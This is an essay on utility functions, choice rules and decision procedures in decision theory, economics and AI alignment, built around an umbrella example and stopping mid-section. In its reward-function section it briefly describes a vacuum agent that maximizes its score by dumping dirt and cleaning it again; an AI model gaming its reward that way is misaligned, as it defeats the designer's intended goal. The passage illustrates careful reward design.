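# Utility functions and decision procedures in decision theory, economics and AI alignment

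## Preferences, utility functions, choice rules, policies and algorithms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and firms, decision theorists use them to state what a rational person would choose under uncertainty, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify what a machine should bring about. A decision procedure is the process, in a brain or a computer, that produces a choice. An agent can maximize expected utility, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, without calculating anything, and two agents with identical utilities can behave quite differently. People easily confuse utility functions with decision procedures because "maximize expected utility" sounds like an instruction to calculate. The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field that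 tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, because alignment researchers often argue from what a system "maximizes" to what it will do.

The word "agent" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition includes even a pocket calculator, though the chapter notes that calling a calculator an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. The wide sense suits a comparison of programs because some programs choose well without deliberating.

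### Ranking outcomes and gambles

Someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* distinguishes three outcomes: the walker ends up dry without an umbrella to carry, dry but carrying one, or wet. Suppose these are worth 10, 8 and 0, and let p be the probability of rain.

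| | No rain (probability 1 − p) | Rain (probability p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the umbrella | dry, unencumbered: 10 | wet: 0 |
| Carry the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 8 | dry, encumbered: 8 |

The layout follows Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, which set out economics' best-known theory of choice under uncertainty. The columns are states of the world, which the walker cannot control. The rows are acts, which are formally functions from states to outcomes.

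A preference relation compares options two at a time. The notation A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the preferences are incomplete. The agent then has no ranking of the pair, whereas an indifferent agent ranks the two equally. The walker's preferences over the three outcomes are complete: dry and unencumbered ≻ dry and encumbered ≻ wet.

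A utility function u represents such a ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Only the order of the numbers matters for representing the ranking, so 10, 9 and 0 would represent the walker's ranking as well as 10, 8 and 0.

Gambles ask more of the numbers. A prospect, also called a gamble or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes, written L = {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}. Leaving the umbrella at home is the prospect {dry and unencumbered, 1 − p; wet, p}. Carrying it gives the middle outcome for certain. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

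EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Carrying the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) + 0p = 10(1 − p). Carrying it has the higher expected utility when 8 > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.2. At p = 0.2 the two are equal, and the walker can break the tie by leaving the umbrella at home.

When the options are gambles, the spacing of the numbers matters. Raising the middle value from 8 to 9 keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same but lowers the threshold to 0.1. Doubling all three numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 19 and 3, and the threshold stays at 0.2. As in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, one can change the zero point and the size of the unit, but not the relative sizes of the gaps. Decision theorists work out these relative sizes from an agent's preferences among gambles.

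### Three programs with one policy

Picking an act requires a utility function, a forecast and a choice rule, which is a formula that ranks options given beliefs and utilities. The expected-utility rule is "choose the act a for which EU(a) is largest", or argmaxₐ EU(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) splits expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", its name for the rule. The split is useful because a critic can reject any one of the three and keep the others.

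A policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations an agent might have, π: observation histories → actions. The walker observes only the morning's forecast, so the policy is π(p) = carry if p > 0.2, otherwise leave. Computer scientists also call this map the agent function. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which is an abstract mathematical description, from the agent program, which is a concrete implementation that runs on some physical system. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian write the policy that a program l implements on a machine M as f = Agent(l, M). One finds f by working out what the program would do after every possible sequence of observations. The decision procedure is the program l, or whatever plays the same role in a person.

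Suppose that forecasts come in whole percentages. Each of these programs implements the walker's policy:

- The expected-utility program stores the numbers 10, 8 and 0. It takes in p, computes 10(1 − p), compares the result with 8 and returns the act with the larger value.
- The threshold program stores the single number 0.2. It returns "carry" if p is larger and "leave" if not.
- The lookup program stores a table of 101 entries, one for each forecast from 0 to 100 percent. The first 21 entries read "leave" and the other 80 read "carry". The program finds the row and returns what is there.

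Someone who saw only the forecasts and the umbrellas could not tell these programs apart. Their internal workings have little in common, and only the expected-utility program contains any utilities. The programmer who wrote the threshold program may have calculated 0.2 from the utilities, as 1 − 8/10, or copied it from a neighbor.

*Intelligent Agents* describes a similar case, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its short program tells it to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. If the machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score. The program is rational by that standard, although it contains no utility function.

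The umbrella programs differ in how easily they can be updated. Suppose the walker gets a lighter umbrella, so that carrying it is worth 9. In the expected-utility program, changing one stored number is enough to change the behavior. In the threshold program, someone has to redo the algebra and change the threshold to 0.1. In the lookup program, someone has to rewrite the ten entries for forecasts of 11 to 20 percent. The kind of flexibility the expected-utility program has is the main reason *Intelligent Agents* gives for building explicit goals or utilities into a machine. Lookup tables can also be too large to build, since one for chess would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

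The three umbrella programs share a policy only if all of them finish before the walker reaches the door. Russell and Subramanian define a policy by what the agent does at each moment, and the agent does nothing while its program is still computing. If the expected-utility program took an hour, the walker would stand in the hall until it finished, which is a different policy. For the same reason, no program on a given machine can implement some policies, even when a program could eventually work out the right answer. Russell and Subramanian also use "decision procedure" more narrowly than most writers do, for a component that recommends an action and that they describe only by its running time and the quality of its recommendation.

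### One utility function with several policies

The threshold of 0.2 depends on both the utilities and the expected-utility rule, so a different rule can produce a different policy from the same utilities. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) sets out four rules for an agent who knows the possible states but has no information about how likely they are. The best known is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. A second rule picks the option with the highest unweighted average utility across states. The Hurwicz criterion scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, where the weight h on the best outcome, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With the walker's utilities,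 the four rules give the following results.

| Rule | Carry | Leave | Resulting policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 8 | 10(1 − p) | carry when p > 0.2 |
| Worst case | 8 | 0 | always carry |
| Plain average | 8 | 5 | always carry |
| Hurwicz | 8 | 10h | never carry if h > 0.8; always carry if h < 0.8 |
| Minimax regret (smaller is better) | 2 | 8 | always carry |

The worst-case walker brings the umbrella on a forecast of 1 percent, because p appears nowhere in the calculation. A very optimistic Hurwicz walker leaves it at home on a forecast of 99 percent. Both value the three outcomes at 10, 8 and 0, exactly as the expected-utility walker does. Bradley presents these rules for cases where probabilities are missing, so it would be odd to use them with a trustworthy forecast in hand, but nothing in the utility function rules that out. (Causal and evidential versions of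 expected utility can also part ways, though not in a case like this one, where the walker's choice neither affects the rain nor gives any further evidence about it.)

The inference fails in the other direction too. A neighbor who sees the walker carry an umbrella every day can't tell whether the walker applies the worst-case rule or maximizes expected utility and likes umbrellas. If carrying one is worth 11, maximizing expected utility means carrying it at every forecast, because 11 is always greater than 10(1 − p). The 0.2 threshold is just as ambiguous. Suppose another walker finds the umbrella a nuisance, so that staying dry with it is worth only 6, and treats every chance of rain as twice what the forecast gives, up to certainty. This walker carries the umbrella when 6 > 10(1 − 2p), which also means when p > 0.2. Both walkers therefore carry umbrellas on exactly the same forecasts, even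 though their utilities differ and one of them is making a mistake.

Deriving a policy from a utility function, or a utility function from a policy, requires a choice rule and beliefs. Neither the utility function nor the policy determines which program implements the policy.

### Reward functions

A reward function is a numerical signal that engineers use to train a system or define a task. A common form is R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. The rewards usually arrive step by step, and the score for a whole history is their sum. The vacuum cleaner's one point per clean square per time step is a reward in this sense. *Intelligent Agents* calls its total over 1,000 steps a performance measure, which is a designer's standard for judging sequences of environment states.

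The designer has to choose that standard carefully. A machine rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects can score highest by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The chapter's advice is to reward the result the designer wants, a clean floor, rather than the behavior the designer expects to produce it.

A reward function describes the set-up in which a system is trained or tested, and need not describe anything inside the system. For example, an engineer might give a robot 10, 8 or 0 points after each walk, depending on the outcome. After enough walks under enough forecasts, training with these points might leave the robot with the threshold program or the lookup table, neither of which contains the three numbers.

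### What each field means by the words

Economists usually use "utility function" to mean a representation of an agent's preferences, and often of the agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility associates contemporary economists in particular with the view that the function is a convenient way to represent preferences and need not correspond to any real quantity. Many economists also hold that preferences merely record what someone chooses or would choose. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. They generally use "utility function" to mean one in which the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful, such as a vNM utility function, which is derived from preferences over gambles that satisfy John von Neumann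 and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms.

Writers on AI alignment use the term "utility function" more loosely. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, a forum post from QURI, a group that wanted to write utility functions as code and use them for real decisions, reports frequent confusion within the group and with outsiders. It separates a person's ultimate values from the worth of particular things, such as a dollar gained or a headache. It also distinguishes among a description of behavior, an estimate fitted to data, a guess at what someone's utilities ought to be, and a function that a program optimizes. In the comments, one reader took the default meaning to be a function over entire histories of the world, then looked for support and found none.

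Even one researcher may use "utility function" in two senses. For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function scores histories of the environment and is part of the designer's problem. It lies outside the agent, though the agent may contain a copy. In *Intelligent Agents*, which Russell also co-wrote, an agent's utility function is essentially an internal version of the designer's performance measure. An economist could attribute the same utilities, 10, 8 and 0, to each of the three umbrella programs because they fit what each program does, but an engineer would find a utility function in the code of only one.

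"Decision theory" also has several meanings. As the name of a subject, it covers the study of how people do choose and how they should, and Bradley includes in the study of how they should choose both the criteria they should apply and the procedures they should follow. Economists mostly use the term for the formal theory of choice under uncertainty, with its axioms and the utility functions that follow from them. Philosophers also speak of *a* decision theory, meaning a particular choice rule, as in "causal decision theory". Alignment researchers have adopted that usage, and some extend it to the algorithm that applies the rule. The quantity and the rule are also easily merged. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *expected utility*, for example, defines expected utility as a probability-weighted sum and then describes a rational decision maker as one who takes the action with the most of it.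 Someone who asks which decision theory an AI system "has" could be asking about its choice rule, its policy or its code. For the lookup program, only the questions about policy and code have a definite answer.

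## Constructing a utility function from choices

The umbrella example took the utilities 10, 8 and 0 as given, but an observer could have worked them out from the walker's preferences. Modern decision theorists derive utilities from preferences in this way. Earlier economists started with pleasure instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely agreed that people seek pleasure, and they took someone to prefer X to Y when X brought more of it. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticized this approach, and Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

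### Certain outcomes

Suppose the walker also owns a heavy raincoat, which keeps off the rain but is uncomfortable in any weather. There are now four outcomes: dry and unencumbered, dry with the umbrella, dry in the raincoat, and wet. An observer asks the walker about every pair. The answers give a utility function if they meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
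- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The observer can then score each outcome by counting the outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Being unencumbered gets 4, the umbrella 3, the raincoat 2 and getting wet 1. This works for any finite set. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every outcome counted for B, so A's count can't be lower than B's. If A ≻ B, A's count is higher because it also includes A, and B's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases.

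The converse also holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ordinal utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. If someone prefers the umbrella to the raincoat, the raincoat to getting wet, and getting wet to the umbrella, the umbrella's utility would have to be larger than itself. Incomplete preferences can't be represented either, because any two numbers can be compared even if the agent has no view on how the options compare. The encyclopedia's example of options an agent may have no view on is two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

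Whether gaps in a person's preferences are common depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just records of choices, they are complete whenever the person has to pick something, but if they are judgments, the person may never have made some of them. Many philosophers therefore don't require completeness, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill in the gaps without violating the other conditions. There may be several ways to do that, in which case more than one ranking fits what the person thinks.

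### Gambles

The counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give only an order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, suggested using gambles to find the spacing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the agent's best and worst outcomes, and give them utilities of 1 and 0.
2. Take an outcome in the middle. Offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q.
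3. Adjust q until the agent is indifferent. The middle outcome's utility is that value of q.
4. Repeat for every other outcome.

With the umbrella as the middle outcome, the walker might keep the umbrella when q is 0.5, take the gamble when q is 0.9, and be indifferent at 0.8. The umbrella's utility is then 0.8. Going out without an umbrella is a gamble of this kind, with q = 1 − p, so the walker's threshold of p = 0.2 gives the same utility. Multiplying 1, 0.8 and 0 by ten gives the original utilities. Suppose the raincoat's utility, measured the same way, is 0.6.

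The observer can then use these numbers to predict choices they never asked about. Suppose a friend tosses a coin to decide whether to lend the walker an umbrella or a raincoat. The walker regards the umbrella as equal to an 80 percent chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and the raincoat as equal to a 60 percent chance. Replacing each prize with its equivalent gamble turns the friend's offer into a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 chance of the best outcome, which is also the offer's expected utility. The same replacement works for any gamble, so a gamble's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would regard as equal to it.

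The replacement is legitimate only if the agent's preferences among gambles satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent ranks any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ {A, p; C, 1 − p}.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}.

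Here A, B and C can be outcomes or gambles. Continuity guarantees that step 3 finds a value of q. Independence allows the observer to replace a prize with an equally good gamble without changing the agent's ranking. A further technical assumption is that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles like the one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities.

The vNM theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all gambles L and M,

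L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form u′ = au + b, with a > 0.

The raincoat shows why the change has to be linear. Compare wearing it with a fair gamble between the best and worst outcomes:

| Utilities of best outcome, raincoat and worst outcome | Raincoat | Fair gamble | Predicted choice |
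| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | raincoat |
| Doubled: 2, 1.2, 0 | 1.2 | 1 | raincoat |
| Squared: 1, 0.36, 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 | gamble |

Squaring keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the squared numbers are still a valid ordinal utility function. But they are wrong as vNM utilities, because expected utility calculated from them doesn't favor the raincoat, which the walker prefers.

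Squaring the expected utilities after averaging still keeps every pair of gambles in the same order. The raincoat, for example, scores 0.36 and the fair gamble 0.25. HET Website's *The Early Debates* makes the general point that the utilities of outcomes are cardinal, meaning that their spacing carries information, but the utilities of gambles are not. It says the early disputants missed this, and stresses that the theory starts with preferences over gambles and derives the utilities of outcomes from them.

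### When no utility function fits

Continuity and Independence both have critics. Continuity implies that an agent would accept some gamble involving any outcome, however terrible, if the chance of that outcome were small enough. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death.

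The best-known problem for Independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

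Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because it removes any risk of leaving with nothing, and prefer L₃ to L₄, because they might well get nothing either way. No utility function gives both preferences. With u($0) set to 0, preferring L₂ to L₁ requires u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). Preferring L₃ to L₄ requires the opposite inequality.

An observer could still run the four steps on such a person and come away with a number for each prize. The numbers would then mispredict one of these two choices. It therefore takes further gambles, beyond those needed to fill in the numbers, to find out whether someone has a vNM utility function at all. (Whether a rational person ought to satisfy the axioms is a separate question.)

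### Deriving probabilities as well

The vNM procedure needs gambles with known probabilities, but in most real choices the probabilities aren't known. The encyclopedia's example is a mountaineer who has weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far they apply to the day of the climb. Savage's theory, the source of the table of states and acts in the umbrella example, handles such cases by deriving both the agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences.

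We can measure how likely the walker thinks rain is by offering a choice between $10 if it rains and $10 if a ticket drawn at random from 100, numbered 1 to 100, has a number no higher than k. If the walker is indifferent when k is 20, the walker evidently gives rain a probability of 0.2. Savage defined "more likely" through preferences between bets, without using tickets. On his definition, one event is more likely than another for an agent if the agent would rather get a good prize when the first happens than when the second does. His axioms make these comparisons consistent and fine-grained enough to yield numerical probabilities.

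| Axiom | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | The ranking of two acts does not depend on what they yield in states where both yield the same outcome. |
| P3, state neutrality | Learning which state is actual does not change the ranking of outcomes. |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
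| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6 | If f ≻ g, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing what f or g yields in any one of them does not alter the preference. |

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, Savage proved, there is a unique probability function P and a utility function u, unique up to a positive linear change of scale, such that the agent ranks every act f by

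U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s and f(s) is the outcome of f in s. This theorem runs in one direction only. P5 and P6 are there to make the proof work and are hardly demands of rationality. A walker who distinguishes just two states, rain and no rain, can maximize expected utility perfectly well and still violate P6, because neither state divides into smaller events.

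The split between probability and utility rests on a further assumption. Suppose that the walker is indifferent between $10 if it stays dry and $10 if it rains. Savage's method gives each state a probability of 0.5. But perhaps the walker thinks rain is only 20 percent likely and values money four times as much when it rains, because it then pays for a taxi. Write u₁ for the utility, on Savage's scale, of what an act yields if it stays dry, and u₂ for the utility of what it yields if it rains. Then

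0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 0.8(0.625u₁) + 0.2(2.5u₂).

The two sides are equal for every act, so one cannot tell from any choice among acts which beliefs the walker holds. More generally, one can multiply a state's probability by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number without changing any act's expected utility, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

Savage excluded the taxi reading by assumption. Bradley explains that Savage required the desirability of a consequence not to depend on the state in which it occurs or on the agent's beliefs. P3 does not guarantee this, because it concerns only the order of the outcomes, and the walker who wants taxi money prefers $10 to nothing in any weather. With a rich enough set of states, that walker could satisfy all six axioms, and the theorem would still give a probability of 0.5 when the walker's actual degree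 of belief is 0.2. P is unique only among representations that give each outcome the same utility in every state.

One repair is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "$10 and a taxi to pay for" and "$10 on a dry day" count as different outcomes. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields the taxi outcome on a dry day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act whose outcome is a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody can perform that act, so an observer can't learn where people rank it by watching what they do, and would have to ask them about it hypothetically.

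### Mistakes in reading the numbers

The observer assigned the raincoat a utility of 0.6 because of how the walker ranked it against gambles, so that number can't have caused the walker to prefer the raincoat to the fair gamble, which has a utility of 0.5. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) says that students of expected utility easily mistake utilities for causes of preferences. They calculate the utility of a coin toss for $100 as U($100)/2 + U($0)/2, and the calculation looks like a causal explanation of why someone wants the gamble.

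The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the "causal utility fallacy". Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, discusses Binmore's example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose either Dove, the cooperative strategy, or Hawk, the uncooperative one. Each player gets 3 if both play Dove and 2 if both play Hawk. If they differ, the Hawk player gets 4 and the Dove player gets 1. In Binmore's account, the theorist asks what one player, Adam, would do if he knew that the other, Eve, had chosen Dove. If Adam would choose Hawk, the theorist assigns that outcome a larger number than the outcome where both play Dove. Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say afterwards that Adam chooses Hawk because its utility is greater.

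Lehtinen agrees that utilities don't give Adam reasons, but accepts the sentence as a description of his preferences, since Adam prefers that outcome and the theorist has already assumed that he picks what he prefers. Lehtinen also denies that the numbers could come from choices in the game itself. Adam never gets to choose between both players playing Dove and both playing Hawk, yet the game assigns those outcomes 3 and 2. This seems right, and it applies well beyond games, because the construction requires the agent's ranking of all the outcomes and ordinary behavior reveals only a few of the comparisons.

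Utilities are still useful for prediction. The observer measured the utilities of the umbrella and the raincoat separately, and could use them to predict what the walker would think of the friend's coin toss. That prediction could have failed. A successful prediction is evidence that the walker's preferences satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show what in the walker's head produced those preferences.

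Another mistake is to adjust expected utility for risk when the utilities already reflect the person's attitude to risk. Suppose Rosa is indifferent between $35 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, her utility for $35 is 0.5. An adviser who sees that the options have equal expected utility, but tells her to take the $35 because she dislikes risk, counts that dislike twice. The toss pays $50 on average, and the utility of $35 is as high as 0.5 because Rosa is willing to accept $35 in its place. If she preferred the $35 to the toss, its utility would be above 0.5. Subtracting something for risk after taking the expectation gives a new choice rule that contradicts the answers used to assign the utilities.

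Rosa's utilities rise by 0.5 between $0 and $35 and by another 0.5 between $35 and $100. These equal gaps show only that she is indifferent between $35 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. They don't show whether the two improvements would please her equally. The improvements might, if each extra dollar brings her less pleasure than the one before. But she might instead enjoy every dollar equally and hate uncertainty, in which case the second improvement would please her almost twice as much. Her choices would be the same in both cases. Economists worked on this question for years, and the HET Website lists papers on it from Milton Friedman and Savage's in 1948 to William Baumol's in 1958.

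Ratios of utilities mean even less than differences. An umbrella with utility 0.8 isn't twice as good as an option with utility 0.4, because adding 1 to every utility changes the figures to 1.8 and 1.4 without changing any choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that, for such ratios to mean anything, one would have to argue that some particular option has a better claim than the others to be the zero point.

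Comparisons between people fail for a similar reason. Suppose Rosa and Tom are out in the rain with one spare umbrella. On scales from 0 to 1, the umbrella is worth 0.8 to Rosa and 0.6 to Tom, so giving it to Rosa appears to do more good. But the theorem allows Tom's utilities to be multiplied by ten, which makes the umbrella worth 6 to him even though nothing about either person has changed. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 avoids the ambiguity, but it treats the gap between best and worst as equally large for everyone, which no choice between gambles can confirm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people could rank every option and every lottery the same way, although one finds some options excellent and others sheer torture while the other finds nothing very good.

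Many economists have concluded that such comparisons are impossible. Narens and Luce (1983) report that the arguments usually rest on principles like those of the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. The vNM construction shows only that preferences over gambles don't supply a common unit, and other information might supply one. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, argues that supplementing the theory of gambles gives a natural way to make the comparisons, though not for everybody.

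### Could the numbers mean more?

Some philosophers think utilities do measure how strongly a person wants things, and that gambles are just a convenient way to detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes concede that Savage's theorem can't establish this, because the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires, and a different formula might fit the person's psychology better. The notes defend the view by inference to the best explanation. If a person's preferences among a great many acts all fit one set of beliefs and desires, the most plausible explanation is that the person has those beliefs and desires and that they determine the preferences.

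How convincing this reply is depends on the competing explanations. Suppose the walker's desire for the raincoat really has a strength of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the walker takes the square root of each desire before averaging, which acts as a separate dislike of risk. The raincoat then scores √0.36 = 0.6 and the fair gamble scores 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. This walker makes the same choices among all gambles as one whose desire for the raincoat is 0.6 and who averages without taking square roots.

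Preferring the ordinary explanation requires a reason to think that people, or at least rational people, average their desires directly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a simple argument for maximizing expected utility: an adequate rule should take into account every outcome an act might have and weigh the outcomes in proportion to their probability. The square-root rule arguably does that too, since it weights each outcome's score by its probability. The argument would also need the premise that the thing to be weighed is the strength of the desire itself, which is close to what is in dispute.

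Evidence that doesn't come from gambles would help more. In 1936 Franz Alt proposed a way to construct cardinal utilities without lotteries. If a scale of that kind also put the raincoat at 0.6, the match would be hard to dismiss as an artifact of the vNM method. A value of 0.36 would suggest that the walker's dislike of risk is separate from the walker's desires. Even a perfect match would not settle whether Rosa or Tom should get the umbrella, because the relative strengths of each person's own desires don't provide a common unit for comparing Rosa's desires with Tom's.

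## Deciding whether a utility function describes choices or explains them

The walker's choices between gambles put the utility of staying dry with the umbrella at 0.8. On the as-if reading, which philosophers of economics usually call "behaviorism", this number summarizes what the walker chooses or would choose, and nothing follows about what goes on in the walker's head. On the mentalist reading, it describes a real state of the walker, roughly the strength of a desire, which helps to cause the choices.

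On either reading, the observer can predict that the walker will carry the umbrella when the forecast is 30 percent, but only the mentalist reading lets the observer explain that choice by how much the walker wants to stay dry. A mentalist can also work out what the walker would do after learning something new, because the new information changes the walker's belief but not the desire. But the mentalist's claim about desire is riskier, because it can be false even if it fits every choice the walker ever makes.

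### Economics without psychology

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the as-if reading to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Most economists at the time thought nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer demand that did not mention it. He started from a consistency condition that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B never buys B when she can afford A.

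This condition yielded only some of the results economists had derived from utility functions. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition yields all of them, so a shopper who satisfies it buys exactly what someone maximizing a utility function would buy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. The research program had set out to eliminate utility, but it produced tools for building utility functions. Economists now fit a function to observed choices and use it to predict others.

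Milton Friedman defended as-if models on other grounds in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. An expert billiard player, he wrote, makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody believes he does, but the hypothesis still predicts his shots, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow get much the same results. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge their assumptions about maximizing by how accurate the resulting predictions are.

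This is a good defense as long as the player stays at the kind of table he learned on. On a table with a slight tilt, a player who used the formulas could add a term for the slope, while Friedman's player would have to practice. The decision theorist Peter Wakker makes a similar point in a passage that Dietrich and List (2012) quote in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. He accepts models like Friedman's for predicting a limited set of phenomena fixed in advance, but for unforeseen uses he prefers models whose processes match the real ones.

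Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further than Friedman in a 2008 essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics". On Dietrich and List's account, they claim that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something. The two walkers discussed earlier make the same choices about the raincoat, but their desires differ in strength. Gul and Pesendorfer would regard the descriptions of their different desires as the same economic hypothesis, with no further question for economists to investigate.

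### Beliefs and the comparison with psychology

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal a person's preferences only if we also know what the person believes. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers a preference for wasabi will expect her to do it again, but one who knows what she believed will not. Since the same choice can be consistent with opposite preferences, depending on what the person believes, a preference can't simply be a choice.

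Dietrich and List add that psychologists have already had this debate. Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner also wanted to explain behavior from behavioral evidence alone, and some philosophers held that attributing a belief to someone only describes how that person is disposed to behave. Psychologists and linguists largely abandoned these views after Noam Chomsky's 1959 critique of Skinner. Chomsky argued, for example, that children learning to speak never make certain kinds of grammatical mistake, which is hard to explain if they have no inborn capacity for processing language.

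Dietrich and List argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists could likewise use only data on choices and still have theories about what people want.

Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest shows why it matters whether a utility function describes choices or explains them. At home this person always takes the largest apple. As a guest, he takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule against taking the largest, want his host's approval, or rank combinations of apple and setting rather than apples alone. These hypotheses can imply the same choices, but we might distinguish them by asking him.

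Dietrich and List mainly argue that economists should accept that preferences and beliefs exist, because the best economic theories refer to them. Scientists likewise accept the unobservable things their best theories refer to, such as electrons, unless they have a special reason to doubt the theory. The argument relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a preference is the role it plays in directing action, whatever it is made of, so the walker can have preferences without having any numbers in their head.

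I would put more weight on "unless" than Dietrich and List do.

The Allais choices are a particular reason to doubt that people maximize expected utility, even if they plainly have preferences of some kind. So the argument supports the claim that the walker wants to stay dry more strongly than the claim that this desire has a strength of 0.8.

### A man who minimizes his own happiness

In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a man who consistently acts to minimize his happiness, as measured by an ideal instrument. He may have a mental problem, or he may follow a rule of thumb unrelated to what he wants.

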